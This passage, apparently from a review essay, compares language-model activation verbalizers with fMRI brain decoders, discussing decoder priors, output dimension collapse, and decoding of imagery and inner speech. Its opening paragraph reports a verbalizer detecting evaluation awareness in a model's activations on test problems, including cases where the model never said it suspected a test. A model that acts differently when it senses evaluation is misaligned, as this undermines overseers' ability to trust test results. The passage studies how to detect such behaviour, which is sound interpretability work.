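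Comparing two conditions also helps, since a constant prior in the decoder affects both equally. The NLA detected evaluation awareness in 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 sets of test problems, including seven where the model never wrote that it suspected a test. But the texts also differ between conditions, and a verbalizer that recovers part of a well-known test question could itself identify the question as a test. Some descriptions did name the benchmark. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic never raised the rate, but it also changed the text.

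These are good reasons to use descriptions as leads, but weaker evidence that descriptions are reliable, because we don't know how many other leads failed. Causal confirmation also needs a control, as a test on competition maths shows. Researchers asked Gemma-3-27B for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite, and it answered 561. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, and 561 is the smallest of those. The researchers edited the description to match the real question, steered the model with the difference between the two descriptions' vectors, and got the correct answer, 6. But across 65 similar problems, vectors from edited descriptions corrected 11 answers, and vectors taken from other problems corrected 10.

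### What changes without an input text

Most of these checks need an input text, which synthetic vectors lack. NLA descriptions also usually end with a claim about the text's final token. Since a synthetic vector has no final token, this claim is false about where the vector came from and is at best a hint about its content.

Recurrence is also less useful for checking claims about a lone steering vector. When a claim appears at several neighbouring tokens, the verbalizer has produced it from several different activations. A lone steering vector has no neighbouring tokens, and sampling several descriptions of it doesn't make up for this, because claims from the decoder's prior would recur too.

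A second change is plausible but remains a hypothesis. When a vector is unfamiliar or contains little that the decoder can use, the decoder may rely more on its prior, as brain decoders that generate images might also do. A weak signal here doesn't mean a short vector, since verbalizers rescale their input. If a decoder weighed evidence ideally, we could write

log odds of writing c = log odds under the prior + evidence from the vector

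and the prior would take over as the second term approached zero. Real decoders need not behave this way, and none of these studies tests it by making vectors gradually less familiar and measuring how far the descriptions return to the prior.

The nearest evidence mostly supports the hypothesis. Dingeto's small verbalizers gave an activity and an ending for every story, although the activations couldn't contain either. The oracle gave the same few numbers when it couldn't decode the answer. In Pepper and colleagues' experiments, weakly inserted feature directions produced generic descriptions in the style of the training labels. The pirate vector is a partial exception. At full strength, it made the model output only the digit 4, and the oracle returned empty answers instead of its usual guesses.

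A decoder given an unfamiliar vector could also make claims that depend on the vector but are wrong, as happened with the private codes on ordinary activations. Comparing the description with the decoder prior would not reveal these errors, because such claims vary with the vector just as true ones do.

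## Brain decoders and stimuli outside their training set

Neuroscientists who turn brain scans into pictures use decoders that work much like verbalizers. They have the advantage of knowing exactly what the person in the scanner was looking at. For example, they can leave every picture of an animal out of the training set and see what the decoder produces when the person looks at one.

### From a brain scan to a picture

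Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, a slow and noisy sign of nerve cell activity, in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. When someone looks at a photograph, the scan gives a vector with one number per voxel, or about 14,000 numbers for the visual areas.

Most recent methods turn this vector into a picture in two steps. First, a translator, often a linear regression, predicts the photograph's features from the voxels. These features are also a vector, which a neural network computes from the photograph or its caption. Many methods use CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Then a generator makes a picture from the predicted features. In the newer methods, the generator is a diffusion model trained on a large collection of pictures and captions, with no brain data.

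Like a brain decoder, a verbalizer combines a learned reading of a vector with a generator, here a language model that could already write fluently. The sharpness of a brain decoder's pictures and the fluency of a verbalizer's text come mostly from the generator's earlier training, so neither is strong evidence that the details were in the vector.

The comparison has limits. Brain scans are far noisier than activations, which researchers can read exactly. A person looking at a zebra is also in a natural brain state, even if the decoder never trained on zebras. These experiments, including those with imagined pictures, therefore test decoders on vectors unlike their training data. They provide less evidence about vectors that the system under study never produces.

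### Realistic pictures of familiar things

In 2023, Takagi and Nishimoto's method and Ozcelik and VanRullen's Brain-Diffuser produced realistic pictures from the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains brain scans of eight people looking at everyday photographs. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues reproduced these results in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024), then tried both methods on a second dataset, Deeprecon. Its 1,200 training photographs come from 150 categories, and its test images are simple artificial shapes and photographs from other categories.

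The pictures still looked realistic but resembled the originals much less. Even when the person had seen a plain geometric shape, the methods produced a realistic picture that looked nothing like it. An older method called iCNN gave faithful results on both datasets. It predicts features from the middle layers of an image-recognition network, then adjusts a picture until its features match the prediction.

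The critics had a stake in the comparison, since iCNN and Deeprecon both come from the laboratory of Yukiyasu Kamitani, the critique's senior author. Deeprecon has about 8,000 scans per person, compared with 30,000 in the Natural Scenes Dataset. The smaller amount of data might explain part of the drop, although iCNN used the same 8,000 scans.

Shirakawa and colleagues found a likely explanation in the photographs of the Natural Scenes Dataset. When they mapped the CLIP features of the captions, the photographs fell into about 40 clusters, and a single word, such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis", could describe most of them. The test photographs fell into the same clusters as the training ones. Many also closely resembled a training photograph, with the same kind of object in a similar layout.

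They then removed one cluster at a time from Brain-Diffuser's training data and checked whether the predicted features for that cluster's photographs were closest to the right cluster. For many clusters the accuracy was 0%, below the 2.5% expected from guessing, because the translator assigned the photographs to clusters it had been trained on. Accuracy was much higher with a training set of the same size that included the cluster.

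The standard measure in the field largely missed this failure. It asks whether a prediction is closer to the right test image than to another one, picked at random, so guessing scores 50%. Suppose a decoder recognises only categories, and the test images are spread evenly over k of them. Its expected score is

(1/k) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) × q

where q is its accuracy when the two images come from different categories. With 40 categories and q = 1, this is 98.75%, even though the decoder cannot tell one giraffe from another. In the experiment with removed clusters, the score often stayed above 50% where the translator never found the right cluster.

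In a harder test, predicted features passed only if they were closer to the right test photograph than to any of the 8,859 training photographs. Brain-Diffuser's CLIP features passed almost 0% of the time, while the features that iCNN uses did moderately well. The test is very demanding because the training set contains near twins of the test photographs, so the failure alone might show only that the CLIP features miss fine detail.

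The choice of which pictures to publish also affected how accurate the decoding looked. Takagi and Nishimoto generated five pictures for each photograph and showed the one most similar to it. Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled each voxel's values across the test photographs, which destroyed all information about what the person had seen, and picking the best of five still gave some convincing matches. In a later report, Takagi and Nishimoto instead showed three of the five pictures, chosen at random.

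Finally, the researchers gave each generator the photograph's true features instead of features translated from brain activity. The two newer methods produced pictures with the right subject but a different appearance, while iCNN recovered something close to the original. So even with a perfect translator, the newer methods would not have reproduced what the person saw.

Shirakawa and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain why realistic pictures are so persuasive. If accurate pictures always look realistic, then

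P(accurate | realistic) = P(accurate) / P(realistic)

Suppose that 10% of a method's pictures are accurate, and that all of these look realistic. If only 12% of its pictures look realistic, 83% of the realistic ones are accurate. If a better generator makes every picture look realistic, that share falls to 10%, even though the decoder is just as good at reading the scan. The same holds for fluent descriptions of activations.

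### Output dimension collapse

A linear translator may have no way to output the features of a new category, however clearly the scan shows it. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse, and it follows from the formula for ridge regression, a common choice of translator. Ridge regression chooses the weights W that minimise

Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − Wᵀxᵢ‖² + λ‖W‖²

Here xᵢ is the scan for training image i, yᵢ is the image's feature vector, and λ sets a penalty on large weights. If the n scans are the rows of a matrix X and the feature vectors are the rows of Y, the solution is

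W = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹Y

where I is the identity matrix. The prediction for a new scan x is therefore

ŷ = Wᵀx = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + mₙyₙ, with m = (XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹Xx

The new scan affects only the weights m, so the prediction is always a weighted sum of the training images' features, whatever the person is looking at. No input can produce an output outside the span of those features, which is the set of all such sums.

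For example, suppose there are only three features: the number of cats, the number of dogs and the number of animals. The training images show a cat, a dog, and a cat with a dog:

(1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1), (1, 1, 2)

In each of them the third number is the sum of the first two, so all three targets lie in one plane. Every weighted sum of them lies there too:

m₁(1, 0, 1) + m₂(0, 1, 1) + m₃(1, 1, 2) = (m₁ + m₃, m₂ + m₃, m₁ + m₂ + 2m₃)

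Now the person looks at a horse, whose features are (0, 0, 1). This point is outside the plane, so the translator cannot output it. The nearest point in the plane is (⅓, ⅓, ⅔), which has a third of the cat feature, a third of the dog feature and two thirds of the animal feature. A generator trained on photographs might well turn that into a cat or a dog.

In practice, researchers usually subtract the average training scan x̄ from every scan and the average target ȳ from every target before fitting, then add ȳ back at the end:

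ŷ = ȳ + Σᵢ mᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)

The constant ȳ is the intercept. The weights m have the same formula as before, with the average subtracted from all the scans. In that formula, Xx is the list of dot products between the new scan and each training scan. If the new scan is at right angles to all of them, every dot product is zero, so m = 0 and

ŷ = ȳ

In the example, this is (⅔, ⅔, 1⅓), whatever the person saw. A weak scan, with half the usual deviation from the average, gets a prediction half as far from ȳ. So a linear decoder's prediction moves toward its prior in exact proportion to the loss of usable signal. It is still a hypothesis that verbalizers do the same.

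More varied training data can remove the restriction. Shirakawa and colleagues tested this on simulated brain data, using 500,000 training examples in every run and changing only the number of clusters the examples came from. With few clusters, the translator was perfect on new examples from those clusters but scored 0% on a cluster left out of training. With enough clusters, it did equally well on both. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions, because the training targets have to span the space but don't have to fill it, which would take exponentially many clusters. However, the simulated brain was linear, which suits a linear translator, so real scans may need more variety.

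### How much error no scan could remove

Even without clusters, n training images can span at most n dimensions. Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse*, point out that this alone is a severe limit, since Deeprecon has 1,200 training images and the features iCNN uses have about a million dimensions. They also give a way to measure the damage. If y is the true feature vector of a test image, the best prediction any such translator could make is

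y* = Yᵀ(YYᵀ)⁺Yy

where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, which works even when the ordinary inverse doesn't exist. This is the point in the span closest to y. By Pythagoras' theorem, the error of an actual prediction ŷ splits into two parts:

‖ŷ − y‖² = ‖ŷ − y*‖² + ‖y* − y‖²

A better scan could reduce the first part of the error, but only different training images could reduce the second. Suppose the translator in the example outputs "cat", (1, 0, 1), when the person sees the horse. The squared error is 1. Choosing the wrong point in the plane accounts for ⅔ of it, and the remaining ‖y* − y‖² = ⅓ is unavoidable with these training images.

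The formula for y* contains no brain data, so researchers can compute y* before they scan anyone and change their photographs if the unavoidable error is too large.

Otsuka and colleagues applied this to Deeprecon after replacing iCNN's own translator with ridge regression. The unavoidable part was 70% of the error for photographs from new categories and 40% for artificial shapes. The shapes didn't necessarily come out better, since the avoidable part of their error may have been larger. Pictures made from the best predictions were about as blurred as those made from the scans, while the true features gave nearly perfect pictures. The unavoidable error grew as the researchers cut the training set from 1,200 images to 150. It was also large when the training and test photographs shared categories, so a small dataset can cause the collapse by itself.

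The unavoidable share was even larger with Brain-Diffuser, yet its pictures were photorealistic. Viewers can at least tell from the blur in the ridge version of iCNN that something is missing, whereas a diffusion model fills the gap with invented detail.

### When a sparse translator escapes

The proof works because every feature is predicted from the same voxels, so the same set of weights m applies to all of them. A sparse translator selects a few voxels separately for each feature, so each feature has its own weights and the output can leave the span.

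The horse shows how. Suppose voxel 1 responds to cats, voxel 2 to dogs and voxel 3 to animals of any kind, without noise, so that the horse gives the scan (0, 0, 1). In the training images, the number of animals equals v₃, but it also equals v₁ + v₂. With a very small penalty λ, ridge regression keeps its weights low by using all three voxels:

animals = ⅓v₁ + ⅓v₂ + ⅔v₃

This fits every training image perfectly but gives ⅔ for the number of animals in the horse image, when the correct value is 1. The other two features come out at ⅓ each, so the translator outputs (⅓, ⅓, ⅔), the best prediction from before. A sparse translator limited to one voxel per feature would choose voxel 3 for the number of animals, because only that voxel matches it perfectly. It would correctly output (0, 0, 1).

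The escape depends on two conditions. Each feature must really depend on only a few voxels, and the translator must find them. Otsuka and colleagues show that choosing voxels at random doesn't help. They then analyse a simple filter that keeps the voxels most strongly correlated with each feature. In their model, the score of a voxel that matters exceeds the score of one that doesn't by, on average,

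α = √(γ / (a(1 + σ²)))

measured in units of the scores' random spread. Here γ is the number of training images per dimension, a is the share of voxels that matter, and σ is the size of the noise relative to the signal. With γ = 0.2, a = 0.08 and very little noise (σ = 0.1), α is about 1.6, and the filter finds many of the right voxels. With σ = 5, which Otsuka and colleagues consider realistic for Deeprecon, α is only about 0.3 and the voxels that matter hardly stand out.

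On the real scans, the sparse translator accordingly reduced the error only modestly. With CLIP features it gave no improvement, probably because CLIP spreads each piece of information over many units, so no feature depends on just a few voxels. Sparsity therefore explains only part of iCNN's better results, which Otsuka and colleagues also attribute to improvements in its generator.

### How little of the scan a decoder needs

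A translator could also ignore most of the scan. In *BrainBits*, Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the scan Brain-Diffuser needs by adding a bottleneck, a linear map that compresses about 14,000 voxels to a few numbers. They trained the bottleneck together with the translator so that it kept the most useful information. They also trained a version on random numbers instead of scans to get a performance floor, and gave the generator the true features to get a ceiling.

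| Measure of similarity | Floor (random numbers) | Ceiling (true features) | Share of normal score kept with 50 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim (trained on human judgements) | 0.15 | 0.75 | 75% |
| CLIP | 0.48 | 0.88 | 95% |
| SSIM (local structure) | 0.15 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Pixel correlation | 0.05 | 0.70 | 89% |

The 95% and 100% are less striking than they look, because random numbers already reach about half of the ceiling on those two measures. Random numbers score low on the other two, where the bottleneck still kept 75% and 89%. The 50 numbers also overlapped a good deal. About 16 dimensions held 95% of their variation, compared with about 2,257 for the scans.

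Mayo and colleagues conclude that much of the detail in the pictures comes from the generator. That seems right, although 16 dimensions could distinguish 2¹⁶ = 65,536 pictures if each reliably took one of two values. But sorting a photograph into one of 40 clusters takes fewer than six yes-or-no answers, so the result is consistent with a decoder that mostly recognises categories and a diffusion model that fills in the rest.

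They repeated the experiment on a decoder that turns scans into text, which is closer to a verbalizer. In one example, the true passage was about two people who had been to college, one of whom now had a job washing dogs. Given the whole scan, the decoder wrote about a university and a woman with "a degree in psychology". When the scan was reduced to a single number, the decoder wrote "i ran to the bathroom and threw up". Both outputs read like natural speech, and only a comparison with the true passage shows that the first is partly right and the second is not.

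### Evidence of generalisation to new categories

The developers of the two criticised methods do not seem to have published a formal reply. Shirakawa and colleagues accept that a picture of roughly the right subject can be useful, as long as nobody mistakes it for what the person saw. They also point to older decoders that did generalise.

The clearest case is a 2008 study by Miyawaki and colleagues, who trained a decoder only on scans of people looking at 400 random patterns of light and dark squares in a 10 × 10 grid. The decoder could then reconstruct crosses and letters. It predicted the contrast of each small region separately and combined the results. Its outputs had only 100 dimensions, which 400 random patterns almost certainly span, so output dimension collapse was not an obstacle. Photographs are much harder because their features have many more dimensions.

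*Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI* (Kim, Park and colleagues, November 2026) reports a stricter test on photographs. The researchers took twelve broad categories, such as animals, and removed every image containing one of them from a person's training data. They then used object detectors to check whether the reconstructions contained the right object, such as a zebra when the person had seen a zebra.

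| Decoder | Right object, category in training | Right object, category removed | Share kept | Right object, synthetic scans added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-Diffuser | 33.0% | 7.3% | 22% | 27.3% |
| MindEye2 | 44.3% | 9.6% | 22% | 28.8% |
| Brain-IT | 49.5% | 31.2% | 63% | 38.6% |

Removing the same number of other images made almost no difference, so the losses come from the missing category. Brain-Diffuser's score on a CLIP-based version of the standard pairwise measure fell only from 91.7% to 82.5%, which confirms that this measure misses much of the loss.

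Brain-IT, the newest of the three, kept almost two thirds of its score. It generalised to a category missing from that person's training scans, but it had also trained on other people's scans, which still included the category. MindEye2 had too and gained little from this, so Brain-IT's design probably matters as well.

Kim and colleagues also tested encoders, which predict a scan from a picture. An encoder that had never trained on the person's scans of a category kept 87% of its score, as measured by a decoder that had trained on the category. They attribute this to the encoder's pretrained network being at its input. That network can already represent a zebra, so the encoder only has to learn how such representations relate to voxels. In a decoder, the pretrained network is at the output. The generator can draw a zebra, but the translator hasn't been trained on which scans should produce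 one.

The researchers used this to repair the decoders. They had an encoder predict the person's scans for pictures of the missing category, then added these synthetic scans to the decoder's training data. The last column of the table shows the results. In a check on one person, pictures of the missing category paired with their matching synthetic scans recovered 64% of the lost score. Synthetic scans for pictures from other categories recovered 2%, and pictures of the missing category paired with the wrong synthetic scans recovered 12%. Adding more data or the right pictures was therefore not enough without the matching scans.

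In a further experiment, the encoder had not trained on anyone's scans of the category, yet its synthetic scans still recovered 41% of the loss. Scans of other things must therefore contain some information about how the brain responds to the missing category. This is good evidence that these methods can do more than sort scans into familiar classes. But the decoders benefited only after extra training on pictures of the category, so they still need a wide training set, which the method helps to provide.

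### How far the result applies to verbalizers

The span result is a theorem about linear maps that predict all their outputs from the same inputs. Otsuka and colleagues also prove it for kernel regression, which can be non-linear in the scan but still outputs weighted sums of its training targets. Some very wide neural networks behave like kernel regression during training and have the same limitation. No such proof exists for other non-linear translators, though Shirakawa and colleagues expect similar failures.

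The result applies to language-model verbalizers only by analogy. A verbalizer can combine words in ways that no training description did, as Meng and colleagues' verbalizer did with "deadlines and exhaustion". A verbalizer also usually starts as a copy of the model whose activations it reads, so its layers can already make some use of them, whereas an image generator starts with no ability to use a brain scan.

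Even the linear maps that Meng and colleagues fitted between different models' activations may avoid the problem. Activations have a few thousand dimensions and a text corpus has millions of tokens, so the training targets probably span the whole space. If they do, the theorem still applies to these maps but does not rule out any output.

The analogy is more useful for explaining the kind of description a verbalizer has learned to write. NLAs gave genre labels to differences between two models' activations, much as the translator gave a mixture of cat and dog for a horse. The verbalizer can write other kinds of description, but its training on ordinary activations did little to encourage them.

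## Brain decoders applied to imagery and inner speech

Researchers often train brain decoders on scans of people looking at pictures and then apply them to scans of people imagining pictures, because it's much easier to collect thousands of scans of people looking. If a person imagines a zebra, the decoder receives a different kind of brain activity from any it trained on, whereas looking at a zebra produces a familiar kind of activity even if the picture is new to the decoder. Decoding imagery this way is probably the closest parallel in neuroscience to giving a verbalizer a steering vector.

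Seeing a picture and imagining one produce overlapping brain activity, but with large differences. *NSD-Imagery* (Kneeland, Scotti and colleagues, 2025) reports that activity during imagery has a much lower signal-to-noise ratio, varies along fewer dimensions and has less spatial detail in the early visual areas.

The parallel is imperfect because a brain imagining a zebra is still in a natural state. In that respect, imagery is more like an activation from an unfamiliar kind of text than like a steering vector.

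Another difficulty is that nobody can observe what the person imagined. Researchers compare the decoder's picture with the one they asked for, which may be different. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, a review of imagery decoding, give a limit on the resulting error. Let r be the reconstruction, c the requested picture and s what the person actually imagined. For any ordinary measure of distance d,

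|d(r, c) − d(r, s)| ≤ d(c, s)

If someone remembers a photograph of a beach with the boats in the wrong place, a perfect reconstruction of what they imagined still has an error of d(c, s), the distance between the imagined picture and the photograph. Averaging over more trials doesn't remove this error, since people may misremember a picture in the same way each time. The limit doesn't generally hold for similarity scores such as human ratings.

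### A weaker signal or a different code

Zhang and colleagues separate two ways in which imagery could differ from seeing. They write the brain's response as

x = A · f(s) + noise

where f is the code that turns content s into a pattern of activity, and A is the strength of the response. Imagery might use the same code at lower strength, or the code itself might change. The first is like a vector with an unusual norm, and the second like one with an unusual direction. A decoder has a much better chance with the first, especially if researchers average many scans to reduce the noise.

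Seen and imagined objects seem to share largely the same code in the brain areas that respond to objects. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Reddy and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise four categories of object, where chance was 25%. Classifiers trained and tested on seen objects scored 67%, and those trained and tested on imagined objects scored 50%. Training on one state and testing on the other gave scores of 47% and 52%, so switching states lowered accuracy very little beyond the general difficulty of decoding imagery. In the early areas that map the visual field, however, only the classifier trained and tested on seen objects beat chance.

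Recordings from single neurons also support a shared code for perception and imagery. *A neuronal basis for mental imagery* (Fleming and Dijkstra, 2026) discusses work by Wadia and colleagues, who found that many neurons tuned to particular objects keep that tuning when the person imagines the objects.

Chang and colleagues used activity in the primary visual cortex to decode what people with aphantasia, who can't form mental images at will, were trying to imagine. Unlike in people with ordinary imagery, the patterns did not match those from seeing the same things. A weaker signal doesn't easily explain the mismatch, because the signal was strong enough to decode. So whether a decoder transfers may depend on the person as well as the brain area.

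### Seen and imagined pictures

Kneeland and colleagues built NSD-Imagery to test existing decoders on imagery. The eight participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset returned for one more session, after memorising a letter for each of 18 items. Six items were simple shapes (four bars at different angles and two crosses), six were complex pictures (five photographs and a painting), and six were words such as "stripes" and "banana". In some runs the participants saw the letter with its picture. In others they saw only the letter and had three seconds to imagine the picture inside a frame. The decoders had not trained on these letters, so they could not use the letter to identify the picture.

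The researchers tested five decoders trained only on seen pictures, using the four participants with complete training data. 500 people judged the results. For each judgement, a person saw the original picture and chose between two reconstructions by the same decoder, one from the scan for that picture and one from a scan for another item of the same type. Guessing would score 50%. Because both reconstructions came from the same generator, a realistic style gave no advantage.

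The table omits Takagi and Nishimoto's method, which did no better than chance on seen or imagined pictures. It includes *MIRAGE*, a later decoder designed for imagery, which its developers tested on the same scans in a separate study.

| Decoder | Simple, seen | Simple, imagined | Complex, seen | Complex, imagined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 80.8% | 73.9% | 87.7% | 83.2% |
| MindEye1 | 79.3% | 71.0% | 89.3% | 82.3% |
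| Brain-Diffuser | 71.8% | 68.2% | 88.5% | 82.7% |
| iCNN | 75.9% | 66.8% | 73.2% | 70.0% |
| MindEye2 | 75.5% | 50.2% | 90.6% | 64.8% |

Four of the five decoders kept most of their advantage over guessing when tested on imagined rather than seen pictures. MindEye2 was the best on seen complex pictures but the worst on imagined ones, and it was at chance on imagined shapes. A decoder's rank on seen pictures is therefore a poor guide to its rank on imagined ones, though this conclusion depends heavily on MindEye2. The three decoders ranked just below it on seen complex pictures were within two points of one another on both seen and imagined ones.

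Kneeland and colleagues suspect that MindEye2 failed because it predicts a very detailed set of image features, which break down when the signal is weak. They attribute Brain-Diffuser's success to its simple ridge regression and its use of both image and text features. Another result supports the ridge regression explanation. As they increased one participant's training data, imagery scores improved more consistently for the two decoders that use ridge regression than for the two MindEye decoders, which use deep networks. But the decoders differ in many other ways, and nobody has swapped ridge regression for a deep network, or the reverse, while keeping the rest of a decoder the same.

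Three decoders scored higher on photographs that people imagined than on shapes that people were looking at. Kneeland and colleagues conclude that resemblance to the training pictures currently matters more than the complexity of the target. They may be right, but the comparison favours the photographs, because two bars at different angles look more alike than two unrelated scenes, so the wrong reconstruction is harder to reject for shapes.

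For the same reason, the shapes are better evidence that a decoder reads specific content. Someone could match a reconstruction to the right scene from its general subject, but has to use the angle to distinguish one bar from another. Zhang and colleagues propose a measure that makes this distinction explicit:

Λ = (average score with the right scan) − (average score with another trial's scan)

Everything else about the decoder stays the same. A decoder that recognises only categories gets a positive Λ if the other scan comes from a picture in a different category, but should get zero if it comes from another picture in the same category. The measure has not yet been validated on independent data.

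When pictures were imagined rather than seen, the decoders lost more accuracy on fine detail than on subject matter. Across the five decoders in the table, the pixel correlation between reconstruction and original was 40% to 78% lower for imagined pictures than for seen ones. This is consistent with the weak match between imagery and perception in early visual areas.

Two papers on the same scans give different correlations between how well a decoder reconstructs a picture when people see it and how well it does when they imagine it. *fMRI vision reconstruction methods robustly generalize to mental imagery* (Kneeland, St-Yves and colleagues, 2024) gives a correlation of 0.56, after averaging the ratings for each picture, pooling four decoders (two of them enhanced versions of the others) and leaving out MindEye2. The 2025 paper gives correlations of only 0.13 to 0.22 within each decoder.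 It uses individual ratings, which are noisier and lower the correlation, so the two results may be compatible. The 2024 paper also takes 0.56 to mean that reconstructions of imagined pictures were more than half as similar to the originals as those of seen pictures, but a correlation doesn't measure that.

### A disputed method for imagined photographs

In 2024, Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima announced a method that could reconstruct any natural picture a person imagined. They used the Deeprecon scans, in which three people had memorised 25 pictures and imagined each one when they saw its name. iCNN had already produced recognisable versions of imagined shapes from these scans, but not of imagined photographs. The new method added CLIP features and Bayesian random sampling to iCNN. It picked the right photograph from a pair 75.6% of the time, compared with 50.4% for their run of iCNN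 and 50% for guessing.

Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the method with its released code in *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research*. They had a stake in the outcome, as they did in their earlier critique. They found that the original paper's main figures showed only one participant, whose reconstructions looked better than those of the other two in the supplement. When they ran the code on pictures the paper had left out, the results were poorer even for that participant. Repeated runs on the same scan did not consistently produce reconstructions as good as the published ones.

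Shirakawa and colleagues also objected to the score, because the evaluation compared each picture with its target using the same features that the method, like iCNN, had optimised to make the picture. When they ran the method with CLIP features alone, the pictures looked very different from the targets but still scored about 75% on CLIP features. The same pictures scored close to chance on pixel correlation.

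The 75% score is still evidence that the scan contained some information about the imagined picture, probably its general subject. If the decoded features contained no such information, they would be equally likely to favour the right and the wrong photograph, and the score should be about 50%. But the score doesn't establish the claim that the reconstruction looks like the imagined picture.

Pixel correlation isn't a decisive test of that claim either. In the original iCNN study, people identified 83.2% of the imagined shapes from their reconstructions, but pixel correlation identified only 51.9%. The most useful evidence would be people's judgements of the imagined photographs, which neither the 2024 paper nor the reanalysis provides.

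The reanalysis is more conclusive about the two additions to iCNN. Shirakawa and colleagues removed each addition separately and then both together, and compared the results for all three participants and 25 pictures, using several similarity measures that the method had not optimised. No version was consistently best. The sampling step came after 1,000 steps of ordinary optimisation and changed each pixel by an average of only about 5 on a scale from 0 to 255, so it can't explain much of the method's reported advantage.

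Koide-Majima and colleagues don't seem to have published a formal reply. In their undated *FAQ (English)*, they defend some of the same choices without mentioning the reanalysis. They say they scored each method with its own similarity measure to make the comparison fair, and ran iCNN from its official code. They also say they prepared a test with human judges but left it out because results depend on the judges and the reviewers had not asked for it. The fairness argument is weak because, with a different measure for each method, the gap between 75.6% and 50.4% could come from the measures as much as from the pictures.

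### Recalled videos in words

A method that turns brain scans into sentences is a closer match to a verbalizer. In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) trained a decoder for each of six people on scans taken while they watched about 2,100 short videos. A language model converted each video's 20 written captions into a vector of features, and a linear regression learned to predict these features from the whole-brain scan.

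The method starts each description from a single uninformative token. A second language model suggests words to add or replace, and the method keeps the versions whose features are closest to those decoded from the scan. After 100 rounds, it usually has a readable sentence. Like an NLA, this method favours text that can be converted back into something close to the decoded vector. But the model that converts text into features stays fixed, so the method can't develop a private code like those Dingeto found in small NLAs.

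Horikawa tested the decoders on 72 videos left out of training. When people watched a video, the decoded description identified it among 100 candidates about half the time, compared with 1% by chance. Participants also read a sentence about each video, then closed their eyes and recalled the video. The decoders had never trained on recall, but for the best participants their descriptions still identified nearly 40% of the videos. These results came from averaging five scans per video.

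The method could have produced fluent sentences by guesswork, so Horikawa tested where their structure came from. Descriptions identified the video less accurately when their words were shuffled, so word order carried some information beyond the list of words. When Horikawa trained the decoders on captions with shuffled words, the method produced incoherent sequences, so the language model that suggests words was not enough by itself to produce a coherent sentence.

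The cue is a more serious problem than in NSD-Imagery, because the participants had just read one of the video's own captions. Blood flow responds slowly, so the scan during recall may include some activity from reading. Horikawa therefore also decoded scans from the period when participants were reading and preparing. Accuracy was lower than during recall for everyone and close to chance for most, with one exception. Leaving out the brain's language areas also had little effect on the recall results. These controls make it unlikely that reading explains most of the success.

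A decoder that detected a man, a dog and biting would probably write that the dog bit the man, because dogs bite people more often than the reverse. The videos came from the web and mostly showed ordinary scenes, so Horikawa can't tell how often the decoder got a sentence right using information in the scan about who did what, and how often it correctly guessed what usually happens. Videos of unusual events would distinguish the two.

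### Inner speech

Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, studied four people whose speech was severely impaired by motor neurone disease or a stroke. Electrodes in the motor cortex recorded neural activity while the participants tried to speak and while they used inner speech, imagining words without trying to say them.

For seven short words, the researchers could compare the two codes directly. The words had nearly the same arrangement in both, but were closer together during inner speech. There was also a shift between the two states that was the same for every word and reflected whether the person intended to speak. In the notation used earlier for activations, with m for the shared component and s for the part specific to a word,

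attempted speech: x = m₁ + s

inner speech: x ≈ m₂ + k · s, with k less than 1

So the word-specific part kept its direction but got shorter, while the shared component changed by an amount at least comparable to the differences between words. A missing shared component was enough to make an SAE's decomposition of steering vectors misleading, but a changed one did less harm to the speech decoders. Those trained only on attempted speech recognised inner speech above chance in all three people tested.

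Decoders that also trained on up to an hour of inner speech were good enough to use in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, they got between 14% and 33% of words wrong. These results show that inner speech is readable, but they are not evidence of transfer.

The researchers then looked for uninstructed inner speech. One participant had to remember three arrows and then move a joystick in those directions. The researchers could decode each arrow from activity during the wait before moving with above-chance accuracy, probably because the participant was repeating words such as "up, right, up". This signal was absent when a single arrow or a drawing of the path prompted the same hand movements. When the researchers told the participant to remember the arrows in words, decoders trained on attempts to say the directions also performed above chance. A second participant showed a similar but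 weaker effect.

In another test, two people counted coloured shapes on a screen, and Kunz and colleagues used a decoder trained on instructed inner speech to search their brain activity for numbers. Nobody knew which number a person was thinking of at any moment, but the decoded numbers should increase during the count, and they did. An ordinary language model could have produced this pattern by itself, because it gives "four" a high probability after "three", so the researchers used one that ignored the preceding words. The same procedure found no increase when the participants silently spoke ordinary sentences.

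Finally, Kunz and colleagues asked people to think about something, such as a favourite quotation, or to clear their minds. The decoder produced more words when people were thinking in words. Most of its sentences were gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. The researchers could check the number of words against the instruction, but they couldn't tell whether the sentences matched anyone's thoughts, so they chose not to publish them.

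Silent and spoken words may share a neural code in one person but not in another. *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus*, which studied a different brain area, found evidence of a shared code in only one of two participants. The researchers decoded eight silently spoken words with 55% accuracy in that participant and 24% in the other. Guessing would score 12.5%.

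### Shapes from new depth cues

People can see depth in a flat picture from cues such as shading and outline. They can also see it in a pair of random dot patterns, one for each eye, where small differences between the patterns are the only cue. In *Cue-invariant 3D shape reconstruction from human brain activity*, Yang, Aoki and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder on brain scans of people looking at flat pictures of objects. It predicted features of each object's 3D shape, which a generator turned into a model of the object. The same decoder then reconstructed shapes from scans of people looking at the dot patterns.

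Even the dot patterns might reveal a shape's outline, so the researchers also used slanted bars with matching outlines. They could still decode the slant from higher visual areas. Decoding from early visual areas tended to be worse for the dots than for the pictures. This is a cleaner test than imagery because the experimenters knew which shape was in front of the person. However, the work has appeared only as a poster abstract without scores, so it isn't clear how accurate the decoded shapes were.

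### Which information carries over

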